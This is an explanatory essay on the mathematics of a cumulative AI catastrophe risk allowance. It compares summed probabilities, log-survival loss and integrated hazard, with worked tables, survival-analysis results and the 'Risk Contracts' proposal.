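# What a cumulative AI catastrophe allowance measures: summed probabilities, log survival and integrated hazard

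## What a cumulative risk allowance is, and why it is compared to an oil reserve

A cumulative risk allowance is a limit on the total probability of catastrophe that an activity may impose over a stated period. For AI, the activity is building and using increasingly capable systems, and the catastrophe is human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control. Suppose a government sets the allowance at 10 percent and AI development carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe each year. If we simply add the yearly risks, the allowance runs out after five years.

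At 2 percent a year, a 10 percent allowance lasts slightly longer than five years. The second year's 2 percent applies only if the world survives the first year, which has a 98 percent chance, so the second year adds 1.96 percentage points to the total risk measured from the starting date. The third adds 1.92. After five years the total is 9.6 percent, and development could continue at the same annual risk for another two and a half months before the total reached 10 percent.

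| Year | Chance of reaching the year (%) | Risk in the year, if reached (%) | Added to the total (points) | Total so far (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.00 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 98.00 | 2 | 1.96 | 3.96 |
| 3 | 96.04 | 2 | 1.92 | 5.88 |
| 4 | 94.12 | 2 | 1.88 | 7.76 |
| 5 | 92.24 | 2 | 1.84 | 9.61 |
| 6 | 90.39 | 2 | 1.81 | 11.42 |

Few regulators would worry about a gap of 0.4 points, but it does raise an accounting problem. Every year in the table is equally dangerous for the people living through it, yet each uses up less of the allowance than the year before.

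### Four measures of the same danger

A period can be a year, a month or a single training run. The *period risk*, h, is the probability that the catastrophe happens in a period, given that none has happened before it. The *survival probability*, S, is the probability that no catastrophe has happened by a given date. The *first-occurrence probability* is the probability, judged at the outset, that the catastrophe first happens in a particular period. It equals the survival probability at the start of that period multiplied by the period risk.

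Suppose the period risk is 2 percent in one year and 10 percent in the next. The first-occurrence probability is 2 percent for the first year and 98 percent of 10 percent, or 9.8 percent, for the second. Their sum, 11.8 percent, is the true chance of catastrophe over the two years, and the survival probability is 88.2 percent. Adding the period risks instead gives 12 percent. The total is 0.2 points too high because it counts the second year's risk even in cases where a catastrophe already happened in the first.

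The fourth measure does not depend on dividing time into years, which are an arbitrary unit. It uses the *hazard rate*, the instantaneous rate of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how regulators might slow AI development, gives the example of a hazard rate of 0.01 a month for a year. This adds up to a *cumulative hazard* of 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. When the rate varies, the cumulative hazard is the area under the curve of the rate over time. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) defines the probability of survival, S, as e raised to the power of minus that area.

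They call the area "cumulative risk", but other people use that term for a probability. Unlike a probability, which cannot exceed 1, a cumulative hazard can grow without limit. Gan's figure for a 75 percent chance of catastrophe is a cumulative hazard of about 1.386. Anyone who reads that a policy "uses up 0.3 of cumulative risk" needs to know which the writer means, since a cumulative hazard of 0.3 corresponds to a probability of 26 percent.

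### An allowance and a ceiling

Many proposals for limiting AI risk cap something other than total risk. A *hazard ceiling* caps the risk per month or per year. Gan studies a rule of this type. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, gives the example of less than 1 percent existential risk per company per month.

A company that ran a risk of exactly 1 percent every month would never break the monthly ceiling, but its total risk would reach 11.4 percent in a year and 70 percent in ten years. A 10 percent allowance would stop the same company in its eleventh month. However, the allowance would let a developer take a 9 percent risk in one month, which the ceiling forbids, provided that it then did almost nothing risky for the rest of the span.

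A limit on risk per hour does not limit the total risk over time. The AI Futures Project cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's upper bound of 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour on the chance of a catastrophic failure condition. A fleet that flew 100 million hours exactly at that bound would have about a 9.5 percent chance of at least one such failure, and a fleet that flew more would have a higher chance. Aviation can tolerate this because the industry and its regulator survive a crash and can investigate it. Nobody could do that after an existential catastrophe, which is the main reason to care about the total risk.

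A ceiling on the hazard implies a total risk once there is an end date. In Gan's scenario the dangerous stretch of development may last at most 30 months, and a hazard of 0.01 a month over that time would give a total probability of about 26 percent. Without an end date, the total approaches certainty if the hazard stays at the ceiling, however low the ceiling is. Even at a risk of 0.1 percent a year, the cumulative probability passes a 10 percent allowance in the 106th year and continues to rise.

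The unused part of an allowance also stays available for later, which is why the allowance is compared to an oil reserve. Under a ceiling, any room a developer leaves unused lapses at the end of the month.

### The resource model

Harold Hotelling's *The economics of exhaustible resources* (1931) gave economics its standard model of a resource that people can use only once. The usual example is an oil deposit, which holds a fixed quantity that nothing replenishes. Each barrel the owner extracts leaves one fewer in the ground, so the owner must decide how much to sell this year and how much to keep for later.

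The teaching page *Hotelling's Theorem* explains that oil in the ground is an asset, like money in the bank. If the interest rate is 5 percent and a barrel sells for $60 after the cost of pumping, an owner who sells now and banks the money will have $63 in a year. The owner does better to sell now if next year's price is expected to be $62, and to wait if it is expected to be $65. When every owner reasons like this, sales shift between the years until the price rises at about the rate of interest. Owners therefore have a selfish reason not to use up the oil too fast, because burning a barrel today has a cost beyond pumping it, which is that nobody can burn it tomorrow.

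A risk allowance is similar to an oil reserve. Someone fixes its size in advance, and a risky training run this year leaves less room for a run next year, which might be worth more or be safer to attempt. The holder therefore has to decide when to use the allowance, as an oil owner decides when to extract, and can put a value on what is lost by using it early. A developer who takes that value into account weighs the benefits of a run with a 1 percent risk against the risk itself and also against what else that 1 percent could have been used for.

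Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not write about allowances, but their mathematics gives a deeper reason for the comparison with an oil reserve. They show that humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if the area under the hazard curve is finite, which roughly requires the world to eventually grow ever safer. The total hazard that a lasting civilisation will ever face is therefore limited, like the total oil that anyone will ever burn.

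The five-year example already shows a problem with this comparison. An owner with 100 barrels who pumps 20 a year has none left after five years, but the 10 percent allowance had 0.4 points left. Either the comparison is loose, or percentage points of period risk are the wrong unit and another unit would be used up the way barrels are.

### Risk contracts

The idea of a conserved stock of existential risk appeared explicitly in 2016 in *Risk Contracts*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The post is subtitled "A Crackpot Idea to Save the World" and has a logged writing time of about 35 minutes. It is a sketch with gaps, but it is useful because it sets out rules that a more careful proposal might leave implicit.

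*Risk Contracts* proposes a system modelled on carbon permits. Governments that cap emissions issue a limited number of permits, companies trade them, and total emissions stay under the cap as long as everyone obeys. *Risk Contracts* applies this system to the probability of destroying the world, so anyone who wants to run a dangerous experiment may do so after buying enough permitted risk. In the sample rules, an agent starts with a budget of 5 × 10^−12, or five chances in a trillion, of destroying the world. For every action it takes, it subtracts the probability that the action destroys the world, using ordinary subtraction unless its actions are very highly correlated. It must do everything in its power to keep the balance from falling below zero.

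Two further rules deal with other agents. An agent that transfers part of its budget must first deduct from its own balance an amount for the chance that the recipient will break the contract, which counts a breach as equivalent to destroying the world. An agent that creates a new intelligent agent must hand over part of its budget on the same terms. These rules were written with self-improving AI in mind, where each system builds its successor. Assume that each extra unit of safety work halves the risk that a successor goes wrong, and that the chain of successors has no known end. Each system can then pass on only a fixed fraction of what it received. If the fraction is a half, the first successor needs one unit of work and the tenth needs ten. The work per step grows linearly, and the total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps: 55 units for ten successors and 210 for twenty.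 This is an extreme case of the problem Hotelling's owner faces, because a finite deposit must last through an endless series of ever smaller withdrawals.

One commenter objected that carbon dioxide is easy to measure and its effects are roughly linear for any single emitter, whereas nobody knows how to measure a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending the world, least of all when the danger comes from conflict. The author answered that upper bounds are enough. If an error-checking module is known to cut the chance of a fault in an AI's source code by some factor, the designer can use the budget to work out how many modules to install. That works for faults that engineers understand, but it does little for failures nobody thought of, which another commenter believed are nearly always the ones that matter.

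The same thread contains objections that the proposal subtracts probabilities when it should multiply them, and that a risk already survived has used up none of the budget, so the budget refills. Both challenge the basis for comparing the budget to a stock.

A third question was how to set the initial size of the budget. The author conceded that people would choose it arbitrarily, and suggested elsewhere in the thread allotting 10^−15 to each living human, which comes to roughly 7 in a million for the 7.4 billion people alive in 2016. The question remains open. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists two related problems as unsolved: how to define criteria for acceptable risk that are meaningfully tied to harms, and how to measure risk in a way that accounts for how it accumulates across the whole AI ecosystem.

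### The sizes in the AI debate

*Risk Contracts* answers the complaint about subtraction by saying that the error is negligible when the probabilities are small. That is certainly right at five in a trillion, but the figures people discuss for AI run from about 0.3 percent to 75 percent, which is 600 million to 150 billion times larger.

The economist Charles Jones uses figures near the bottom of the range. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* starts from a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, the size of the Covid-19 threat in the United States. Jones writes that many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, and he uses 1 percent to illustrate the value of avoiding such a risk. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, report that he puts the chance of total catastrophe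 at roughly 15 percent even under the project's preferred plan, an international agreement to slow development. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, runs its model at 25 percent and at 75 percent. The AI Futures Project offers 75 percent as an illustrative figure for development at full speed and around 40 percent for development under strict risk assessment. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting from the standpoint of people now alive, which would support a large allowance.

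These numbers estimate different quantities. They cover different time spans, and some are conditional on policies that may never exist; the paper setting out the international plan gives it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. The numbers still show why a risk allowance must specify its unit. For a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the cumulative hazard is 0.01005, a difference too small for a regulator to detect. For a 75 percent chance it is 1.386, nearly twice the probability, so a rule written in one unit and enforced in the other would allow a different amount of risk.

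The first question is which quantity to subtract from an allowance as periods go by. It could be the summed period risks, as in *Risk Contracts*; the cumulative hazard, as in the economic models; or the *log-survival loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the survival probability and equals the cumulative hazard when risk accrues smoothly. The second question is how large a risk has to be before this choice changes any decision about AI, given that the probabilities themselves are guesses. The third is whether "stock" is the right word even if one of these quantities adds and subtracts like barrels of oil, because a civilisation that has survived a dangerous decade arguably has its full allowance again, whereas a half-pumped oil deposit does not refill.

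## Which quantities add up exactly: the mathematics of compounding risk

To get through five dangerous years, the world has to survive the first year, then the second given that it survived the first, and so on to the fifth. The survival probability is therefore a product:

S = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

Here h₁ is the period risk in the first period and n is the number of periods. The periods need not be independent, because each period risk is already conditional on survival up to that point. If a near miss in year one makes everyone more careful, h₂ is lower and the formula still holds. The formula does require known period risks, which nobody has for AI, but assuming for now that they are known makes mistakes in the arithmetic easier to see.

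The true total risk is 1 − S, and a developer stays within an allowance of A if 1 − S is at most A. Most of the mathematics for tracking this comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event such as death or relapse.

### Summed period risks

With two periods, multiplying out gives

1 − S = h₁ + h₂ − h₁h₂

so the plain sum is too high by h₁h₂. For any number of periods, an identity that Gill proves in *Lectures on Survival Analysis*, notes from a 1992 summer school, gives the exact excess. Take every pair of periods, multiply the two period risks together, and multiply the result by the probability of getting through all the periods that lie between them. The excess is the total over all pairs. With three periods of 10 percent, the two neighbouring pairs contribute 0.01 each and the outer pair contributes 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. The sum of the period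 risks is 30 percent, the excess is 2.9 points, and the true total is 27.1 percent.

The teaching page *The cumulative hazard* explains that total as the expected number of times the event would happen if it could happen repeatedly. Suppose the world could recover at once from a catastrophe and face the remaining periods at the same risk. Over three periods of 10 percent, it would suffer 0.3 catastrophes on average, while the chance of at least one would be 0.271. The excess of 0.029 is the average number of second and third catastrophes. An allowance for the first catastrophe should not have to cover these, because nobody would be left to face them.

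No term in the excess can be negative, so the plain sum is never less than the true total. This is a case of the *union bound*, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events is no larger than the sum of their separate chances. So if a regulator keeps the summed period risks at or below A, the true total is also at or below A.

The plain sum of the period risks is too high by at most half its own square. The survival probabilities in the terms of the excess are at most 1, so leaving them out gives a total at least as large as the excess. That total is the sum of the products of all pairs of period risks. Squaring the plain sum produces each of those products twice, plus the square of each risk, so the products add up to at most half the square. If the period risks sum to 1 percent, the error is at most 0.005 percentage points. At 10 percent it is at most 0.5 points, and at 50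 percent it is at most 12.5 points.

The same reasoning applies to concurrent risks. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed framework for continually estimating an AI system's risk, sets a total budget equal to the sum of the budgets for datasets, hardware and models. If these budgets are probabilities of failure, the union bound guarantees that the probability of at least one failure is no more than their sum, even if the failures are correlated. Budgets of 4, 3 and 3 percent therefore guarantee at most 10 percent overall, and if the three failures are independent, the overall probability is 9.7 percent.

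### First-occurrence probabilities

A more accurate account charges each period only for the risk that the world lives to face. That charge is the first-occurrence probability, which is also the amount by which the survival probability falls during the period. Adding up the falls gives

(1 − S₁) + (S₁ − S₂) + … + (Sₙ₋₁ − Sₙ) = 1 − Sₙ

where S₁ is the survival probability after one period, S₂ after two, and so on. Everything in the middle cancels, so the entries add up to the true total with no error at all.

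Each entry depends on the ones before it. A training run with a 10 percent risk adds 10 points to the total if it comes first, but 5.9 points if it comes after five others like it. The run is equally dangerous to the people alive at the time in either case. Breheny's lecture slides, *Hazard functions*, show the same pattern in deaths in the United States in 1960. The number of deaths at each age peaks in old age and then drops, because few people are left to die. The hazard, which is the risk to those still alive, keeps rising. The falling number of deaths does not mean that it is safer to be 95 than 80, and a regulator should not conclude from a smaller entry that the sixth training run is safer than the first.

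The charges also depend on a convention about the order in which risks are counted. Suppose that the risks of 2 percent and then 10 percent in the earlier two-year example belong to two different companies. Charged in order, they use up 2 and 9.8 points. Another of Gill's identities multiplies each period's risk by the probability of surviving the periods after it, so the first company is charged 1.8 points and the second the full 10. Both methods give the true total of 11.8, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either. The choice could matter a lot to two companies sharing an allowance, though it matters little if a single government runs everything.

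### Log-survival loss

Logarithms turn products into sums, so taking minus the natural logarithm of both sides of the survival formula gives

−ln S = −ln(1 − h₁) − ln(1 − h₂) − … − ln(1 − hₙ)

Each period with risk h has a value, −ln(1 − h), that depends only on that period's risk. The value is 0.01005 for a 1 percent risk, 0.105 for 10 percent, 0.693 for 50 percent and 4.6 for 99 percent. The compounded risk stays within an allowance A exactly when these values add up to no more than −ln(1 − A). That limit is 0.105 for an allowance of 10 percent and 0.693 for an allowance of 50 percent.

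The two companies with risks of 2 and 10 percent use 0.020 and 0.105 of the allowance, whichever goes first. Their total of 0.126 converts back to a risk of 11.8 percent. Treating the two as a single event with that risk also uses 0.126, so moving the boundaries between periods doesn't change the total. A catastrophe that is certain to happen uses an infinite amount, which is more than any finite allowance.

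Reliability engineers arrived at this unit for a similar reason. In *Redefining Failure Rate Function for Discrete Distributions*, Xie, Gaudoin and Bracquemond (2025) start from the usual failure rate for equipment that runs in cycles, which is the probability that it fails in a cycle if it has worked up to then. This is the same quantity as a period risk. They object that the components' rates do not add up to the system's rate in a series system, which stops as soon as any component stops. They also object that the rate cannot keep growing linearly, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Their replacement, the logarithm of reliability before the cycle divided by reliability after it, is the log-survival loss, and it solves both problems. It also rises and falls whenever the old measure does, so switching measures does not change whether a machine appears to be wearing out or improving.

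A world with several AI developers is a series system in this sense, since one catastrophe is enough for the whole system to fail. If two companies each run an independent 20 percent risk in the same year, the combined risk is 36 percent. The negative log of the survival probability is 0.223 for each company, and the two values add up to 0.446, the value for a 36 percent risk.

The blog post *Survivorship curves and existential risk* plots humanity's survival probability over time on a logarithmic scale. A constant hazard gives a straight line sloping down, and a higher hazard gives a steeper slope. A one-off gamble, such as the first use of a dangerous technology, makes the line drop vertically. Taking the gamble later moves the drop but doesn't change its size or the line's final height. The post limits this result to gambles that don't change the hazard that comes after them. If a successful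 gamble makes the world safer from then on, it is better to take it early, provided that waiting would not make the gamble itself safer. So the charges add in any order, but changing the order of real projects may change the risks and therefore the charges.

Log-survival loss is the only measure, up to a constant multiple, that depends only on the size of the risk, rises with it, and gives the same total when people merge or split periods. Two risks of 10 percent merge into one of 19 percent, so the value for 19 percent must be twice the value for 10 percent. Three merge into 27.1 percent, whose value must be three times as large. Two risks of 5.13 percent merge into one of about 10 percent, so each must have half its value. Continuing this way, the value chosen for one risk fixes the values for all the others. The choice of constant is arbitrary, like the choice between miles and kilometres.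 With base-2 logarithms, an allowance of 50 percent equals exactly one unit.

### Two worked allowances

The table applies these measures to two cases. In both, the summed period risks come to exactly the allowance.

| | Five periods of 2 percent, allowance of 10 percent | Five periods of 10 percent, allowance of 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Summed period risks | 10% | 50% |
| Largest possible error in that sum | 0.5 points | 12.5 points |
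| First-occurrence probabilities, added up (the true total) | 9.6% | 41.0% |
| Log-survival loss so far | 0.101 | 0.527 |
| Stock, −ln(1 − A) | 0.105 | 0.693 |
| Stock left | 0.004 | 0.166 |
| Further risk that would still fit, in one period | 0.43% | 15.3% |

The last row comes from dividing the survival probability the allowance requires by the one the world already has. In the 10 percent case, 0.9 divided by 0.9039 is 0.9957, so a further risk of 0.43 percent brings the total to exactly 10 percent. In the 50 percent case, 0.5 divided by 0.5905 is 0.8468, which leaves room for a further risk of 15.3 percent.

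A regulator who sums period risks would stop development after five periods in both cases. With the small allowance, the developer loses only the last two and a half months. With the large one, the developer could have taken a sixth period at 10 percent and then a further risk of 5.9 percent.

A more careful regulator who sums probabilities might divide the allowance evenly across the years in advance. For an allowance of 10 percent over ten years, division gives 1 percent a year and the exact method gives 1.05 percent. For an allowance of 50 percent over the same period, division gives 5 percent a year and the exact method gives 6.7 percent.

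### Splitting the same sum ever finer

The size of the error also depends on how many pieces the sum comes in. Suppose that the period risks always add up to A, and that a developer takes them in one go, or in two equal parts, or in a hundred. The true total falls with every split:

| Number of equal parts | Sum of 10 percent | Sum of 50 percent | Sum of 100 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 50.0% | 100.0% |
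| 2 | 9.8% | 43.8% | 75.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 41.0% | 67.2% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% | 65.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 39.4% | 63.4% |
| No limit | 9.5% | 39.3% | 63.2% |

The bottom row is 1 − e^(−A) because 1 − x is very close to e^(−x) when x is small. For x = 0.01, the two are 0.99000 and 0.99005. Lindqvist (2021), in *Slides 8*, replaces every factor in the survival product with its exponential. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the product becomes e raised to minus the sum of the small risks. The approximation improves as the individual risks get smaller.

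If the period risks sum to A, the true total is at most A. It is at least the limit, 1 − e^(−A), because 1 − x is never more than e^(−x). A regulator who caps the sum at A could therefore leave unused up to the difference between these bounds, which is less than half a percentage point for an allowance of 10 percent and 10.7 points for an allowance of 50 percent.

As a period is split more finely, the compounded risk approaches the risk implied by a constant hazard rate. In Gan's example, a rate of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12. Treated as a single period with a 12 percent risk, the year has a total risk of 12 percent. Four quarters at 3 percent give 11.47 percent, and twelve months at 1 percent give 11.36 percent. Splitting the same 12 percent equally over 365 days gives 11.31 percent, which matches 1 − e^(−0.12) to two decimal places. A cap of "1 percent a month"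 can therefore mean a monthly probability of 1 percent or a rate of 0.01 a month, though the two differ by only 0.05 percentage points over a year.

When risk accrues smoothly, the cumulative hazard and the log-survival loss are the same number. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* has a simple model of this kind, in which disasters of random size strike at some average rate and a certain fraction are large enough to kill everyone. If the population recovers fully between disasters, the smaller ones don't affect the hazard rate, which is the rate of disasters multiplied by the fatal fraction. With one disaster a century and a fatal fraction of 5 percent, the hazard rate is 0.0005 a year. Over a thousand years, the cumulative hazard is 0.5 and the chance of extinction is 39.3 percent.

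### Risk that arrives in lumps

Some risk arises all at once. For example, a company might run a 10 percent risk by releasing a model on a particular day. One definition of cumulative hazard used in survival analysis covers such cases by adding the period risk of the sudden event to the area under the hazard curve for risk that accrues smoothly. The release therefore adds 0.100 to the cumulative hazard, while its log-survival loss is 0.105.

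The gap is small, but it makes the conversion back to a probability inexact. With a cumulative hazard of 0.100, the exponential formula gives a 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe, not the 10 percent assumed. Gill (2001), in *Product Integration*, a short survey for medical statisticians, faults the formula for this because it "gives the wrong generalisation to the discrete case". He also complains that it has no intuitive meaning, unlike the product of survival probabilities that it replaces.

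Suppose that doctors in a small trial follow ten patients and two of them die, in different months. The hazard is 1/10 at the first death and 1/9 at the second, so the cumulative hazard is 0.100 + 0.111 = 0.211. The exponential formula then puts survival at 81.0 percent, although exactly eight of the ten patients are alive. Multiplying the survival fractions gives the correct figure, 9/10 × 8/9 = 8/10. Statisticians call the sum the Nelson–Aalen estimator. They call the product the Kaplan–Meier estimator, and it is a standard way to report patient survival.

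The general tool behind the product is the *product integral*, which the mathematician Vito Volterra introduced in 1887 to solve differential equations and which later fell out of fashion. An ordinary integral cuts time into ever finer slices and adds up a small amount from each. A product integral cuts time in the same way and multiplies, taking from each slice one minus the hazard in it. In a smooth stretch, the hazard in a slice shrinks as the slice does, and the product tends to the exponential. A lump is different because the slice that contains it keeps the whole 10 percent however thin it gets, so its factor stays at 0.9. Breheny's slides write out the result when both kinds are present:

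S = e^(−area under the hazard rate) × (1 − h) for each lump

Suppose a company operates its models for a year at a hazard rate of 0.002 a month and also makes one release with a 5 percent risk. The hazard rate integrates to 0.024 over the year, so S = e^(−0.024) × 0.95 = 0.927, and the chance of catastrophe is 7.3 percent. The log-survival loss is 0.024 + 0.051 = 0.075, where 0.051 is −ln 0.95. Under a 10 percent allowance, the company could take one more risk of up to 3.0 percent.

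A regulator who mixes the two units can permit more risk than the allowance. The regulator might set the stock at −ln(1 − A), as the exact method requires, but then record each release at its cumulative hazard. Under a 10 percent allowance, a 10 percent release would use 0.100 of a stock of 0.105, so some would seem to be left even though the company had used the whole allowance. Using the remainder would bring the true total to 10.5 percent. The error grows quickly with the size of the risk. Under a 50 percent allowance, one 50 percent release followed by smooth risk up to the limit gives a true total of 58.8 percent. Under a 75 percent allowance, the stock would be 1.386, and a release that was certain to cause catastrophe would be recorded as only 1, which is within the limit.

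Log-survival loss is also preferable when risk is lumpy because it does not depend on whether a release's risk is modelled as falling at a single instant or spread over time, a choice that no regulator could check. The danger seems more likely to unfold over the hours or weeks after the release. If a 10 percent probability of catastrophe accrues smoothly over a day, the cumulative hazard is 0.105, but if it all falls at one moment, the cumulative hazard is 0.100. The log-survival loss is 0.105 in both cases.

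Economic models mostly avoid the issue. In Gan's model, advancing the frontier adds danger with each unit of capability gained, and capability rises continuously, so the exponential formula is correct. Real companies release AI models one at a time, so a regulator who borrows the formula has to convert the risk from each release into log-survival loss before adding it.

### Seven rounds of Russian roulette

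Adding probabilities also makes the total depend on how a risk is divided into events. A commenter on *Risk Contracts*, whose rules subtract probabilities from a budget, gave the example of someone who plays Russian roulette seven times with a six-chambered gun, spinning the cylinder before each pull. Each pull has a one in six chance of death. If the player treats the pulls as seven events, they use 7/6 of the budget. If the player treats them as one event, they use 1 − (5/6)⁷, or about 72 percent. The commenter concluded that the system was "vulnerable to redefinitions" and that it counts later risks as though each were the first.

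Mathematically, the commenter is right. 7/6 is a sensible quantity, the number of fatal shots a player would expect if each one could be undone, but it is not a probability of death. Log-survival losses can be added without this problem. Each pull contributes 0.182, and seven contribute 1.276, the same as a single event with a 72 percent risk.

A developer can use up less of a summed allowance by merging risks into longer periods, but this cannot push the true total risk past the allowance. Twelve months at 1 percent each count as 12 points when summed by month and 11.4 when counted as a single year. At 10 percent a month, merging reduces the count from 120 points to 72. The merged figure is the true probability for the year, which the monthly sum overstates. This is a good reason to think that the summed unit is arbitrary, and for a regulator who uses it to write the length of a period into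 the rules, but it does not show that the rule is unsafe.

The author's reply was that the effect is negligible for small probabilities. The excess is at most half the square of the sum, so as a share of the sum it is at most half the sum. For an allowance of 1 percent, the error is at most half a percent of the allowance. For 10 percent it is at most a twentieth, and the worked case had 0.43 percent of room left after five years. Nobody can estimate the risk from AI that precisely, so the reply still holds up reasonably well there. It fails at 50 percent, where the room left was 15.3 percent. That is larger than any of the risks the developer had taken, and a plain sum would have stopped development more than one and a half periods too early.

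So the reply depends on the size of the allowance. Someone who would accept a total risk of 1 percent can use ordinary subtraction and ignore the rest of the mathematics, but someone who thinks a 40 or 50 percent risk might be worth taking cannot. The second person might still like a plain sum as a deliberate safety margin. That is a strange way to get one, because the margin grows when the risks are larger or come in smaller pieces, and nobody has chosen its size. Setting a lower allowance and counting exactly would also provide a margin, with its size chosen openly.

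### What the proofs leave open

First-occurrence probabilities and log-survival loss always agree on whether a sequence of risks fits under an allowance A, because 1 − S ≤ A exactly when −ln S ≤ −ln(1 − A), where S is the probability of surviving the whole sequence. Comparing a plain sum with A is a stricter test, and comparing a lump-by-lump cumulative hazard with −ln(1 − A) is a looser one. These results are proved and don't depend on any view about values or AI.

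The two exact methods can give different individual limits when people share an allowance. Suppose two companies each get half of a 50 percent allowance, and one acts before the other. If they split it by log-survival loss, each may take a period risk of 29.3 percent. If they split it by first-occurrence probability, each gets 25 percentage points of the original total. The first company may then take a risk of 25 percent and the second a risk of 33.3 percent, because the second company's risk counts only in the 75 percent of cases where the first has not already caused a catastrophe. The total risk is exactly 50 percent under either split.

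Which split is fair depends on whose point of view matters. Someone planning at the outset, who wants to minimize the total chance of catastrophe, should count percentage points, since each point is one more chance in a hundred that everything ends. By that measure, the second company's larger risk does no more harm than the first company's smaller one. The people alive when the second company acts would see it differently, because they face a one in three chance of catastrophe even though the world could have ended earlier. Splitting by log-survival loss is closer to their point of view, because it treats equal dangers equally at the time people face them. I would lean towards it for dividing permissions between companies, because otherwise the company that goes last is allowed to take the largest risk.

 

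The proofs also do not determine the size of the allowance, the date on which counting starts, or whether a developer should use the allowance early or late. Someone has to choose these before calculating anything. For the timing of use, an economist would want to put a price on each unit. Moving the starting date by one dangerous year can matter more than the choice between the exact methods. If a 10 percent allowance starts after a year with a 2 percent risk instead of before it, the total risk over the whole period can reach 11.8 percent, even though the calculations contain no error.

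## When the risks are uncertain or linked across periods

The arithmetic so far used a known risk for each period, but a regulator would have only estimates. An estimate of 10 percent can describe two cases with different totals. The assessors may think that every period carries a 10 percent risk, or they may be undecided between two views of the technology whose risks average 10 percent.

Suppose assessors think AI development is equally likely to be safe, with no risk in any period, or dangerous, with a 20 percent risk in every period. The world is certain to survive ten periods in the safe case and has a 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7 percent, chance of surviving them in the dangerous case. The average chance of survival is 55.4 percent, so the total risk is 44.6 percent. Calculating the total from the average period risk of 10 percent gives a figure that is far too high, whether by adding the ten risks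 (100 percent) or compounding them (65.1 percent). The true total can never exceed 50 percent, however long development goes on, because there is a 50 percent chance that development is safe.

### Why survival lowers the next risk

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 worlds are safe and 500 are dangerous. In the first period, 100 of the dangerous worlds end. Of the 900 worlds that remain, 400 are dangerous, and 80 of those end in the second period, so the risk in that period is 80 in 900, or 8.9 percent. Each period that someone survives gives them more reason to think their world is safe.

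| Period | Worlds left at the start | Dangerous worlds among them | Risk in the period (%) | Total so far (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 900 | 400 | 8.9 | 18.0 |
| 3 | 820 | 320 | 7.8 | 24.4 |
| 5 | 705 | 205 | 5.8 | 33.6 |
| 10 | 567 | 67 | 2.4 | 44.6 |

With these updated risks, the survival formula is exact again. The log-survival losses of the ten periods add up to 0.591, which converts back to a cumulative risk of 44.6 percent. An average risk fixed at the outset is the true period risk only for the first period.

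Compounding the average risk would have been right if a separate coin flip determined whether each new system was safe or dangerous. Surviving one system would then give no evidence about the next, and the total risk would be 65.1 percent. So a regulator has to ask whether the uncertainty is about the technology as a whole or about each system. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online critique of arguments for discounting the distant future, quotes the economist Talbot Page on the shared kind of uncertainty: "there is only one 'trial.' Either the catastrophic hypothesis holds or it does not."

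The general rule is an inequality. Write H for the cumulative hazard over the whole span, which now has several possible values. Then

average of e^(−H) ≥ e^(−average of H)

The left side is the true survival probability, and the right side is the survival probability we get by averaging the hazard first. The inequality holds because the curve e^(−H) bends upward, so the midpoint of a straight line between two points on it lies above the curve. In the example, H is either 0 or 2.23. The average is 1.12, which would imply a survival probability of 32.8 percent, but the true probability is 55.4 percent. The two sides are equal only if H is the same in every case.

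*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) writes the left side as an integral over all possible hazard rates, and reproduces a 1998 result by Sozou for one natural spread of beliefs, in which higher rates are steadily less likely. If the average rate is k, the probability of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + kt). With k at 0.1 per period, the probability of surviving ten periods is 50 percent, compared with 36.8 percent if the rate were known to be 0.1. Over a hundred periods the figures are 9.1 percent and 0.005 percent. Unlike in the first example, the cumulative probability of catastrophe approaches 100 percent, because these beliefs give no weight to a rate of exactly zero. The 50 percent limit in the first example came entirely from that weight, so a regulator who relies on such a limit is relying on the chance that AI development carries no risk at all.

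Compounding average risks can also understate the total. Suppose assessors expect a single 20 percent danger and think it equally likely to fall in the first period or the second. The average risk is 10 percent in each period, which compounds to 19 percent, but the true total is 20 percent. Averaging the log-survival losses instead avoids this error, because by Jensen's inequality the result never understates the total.

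In the safe-or-dangerous example, a 50 percent allowance lasts five periods if the average risks are summed and six if they are compounded. With updating, it never runs out. In Gan's model of a similar problem, the regulator must write the rule before learning how productive safety research is, and a guarantee has to hold at every productivity the regulator cannot rule out. Applying the same standard here means planning for a 20 percent risk in every period, which permits three periods. The drawback of this extra caution is that the regulator would stop a technology that has an even chance of being harmless.

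### How much survival proves

Software engineers have used the same two-case model for aircraft. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give the probability of getting through n flights without a software failure as

p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)ⁿ

where p is the probability that the software has no serious faults and q is the chance of failure per flight if it has some. The first term doesn't shrink however many flights there are. This matters because the requirement covers the lifetime of every aircraft of one type, perhaps a billion flights, and flight tests before certification might supply only a thousand. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) reaches a similar floor from cautious assumptions: as the number of future demands grows, confidence in failure-free operation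 shrinks to the lowest probability that the evidence allows for fault-free software.

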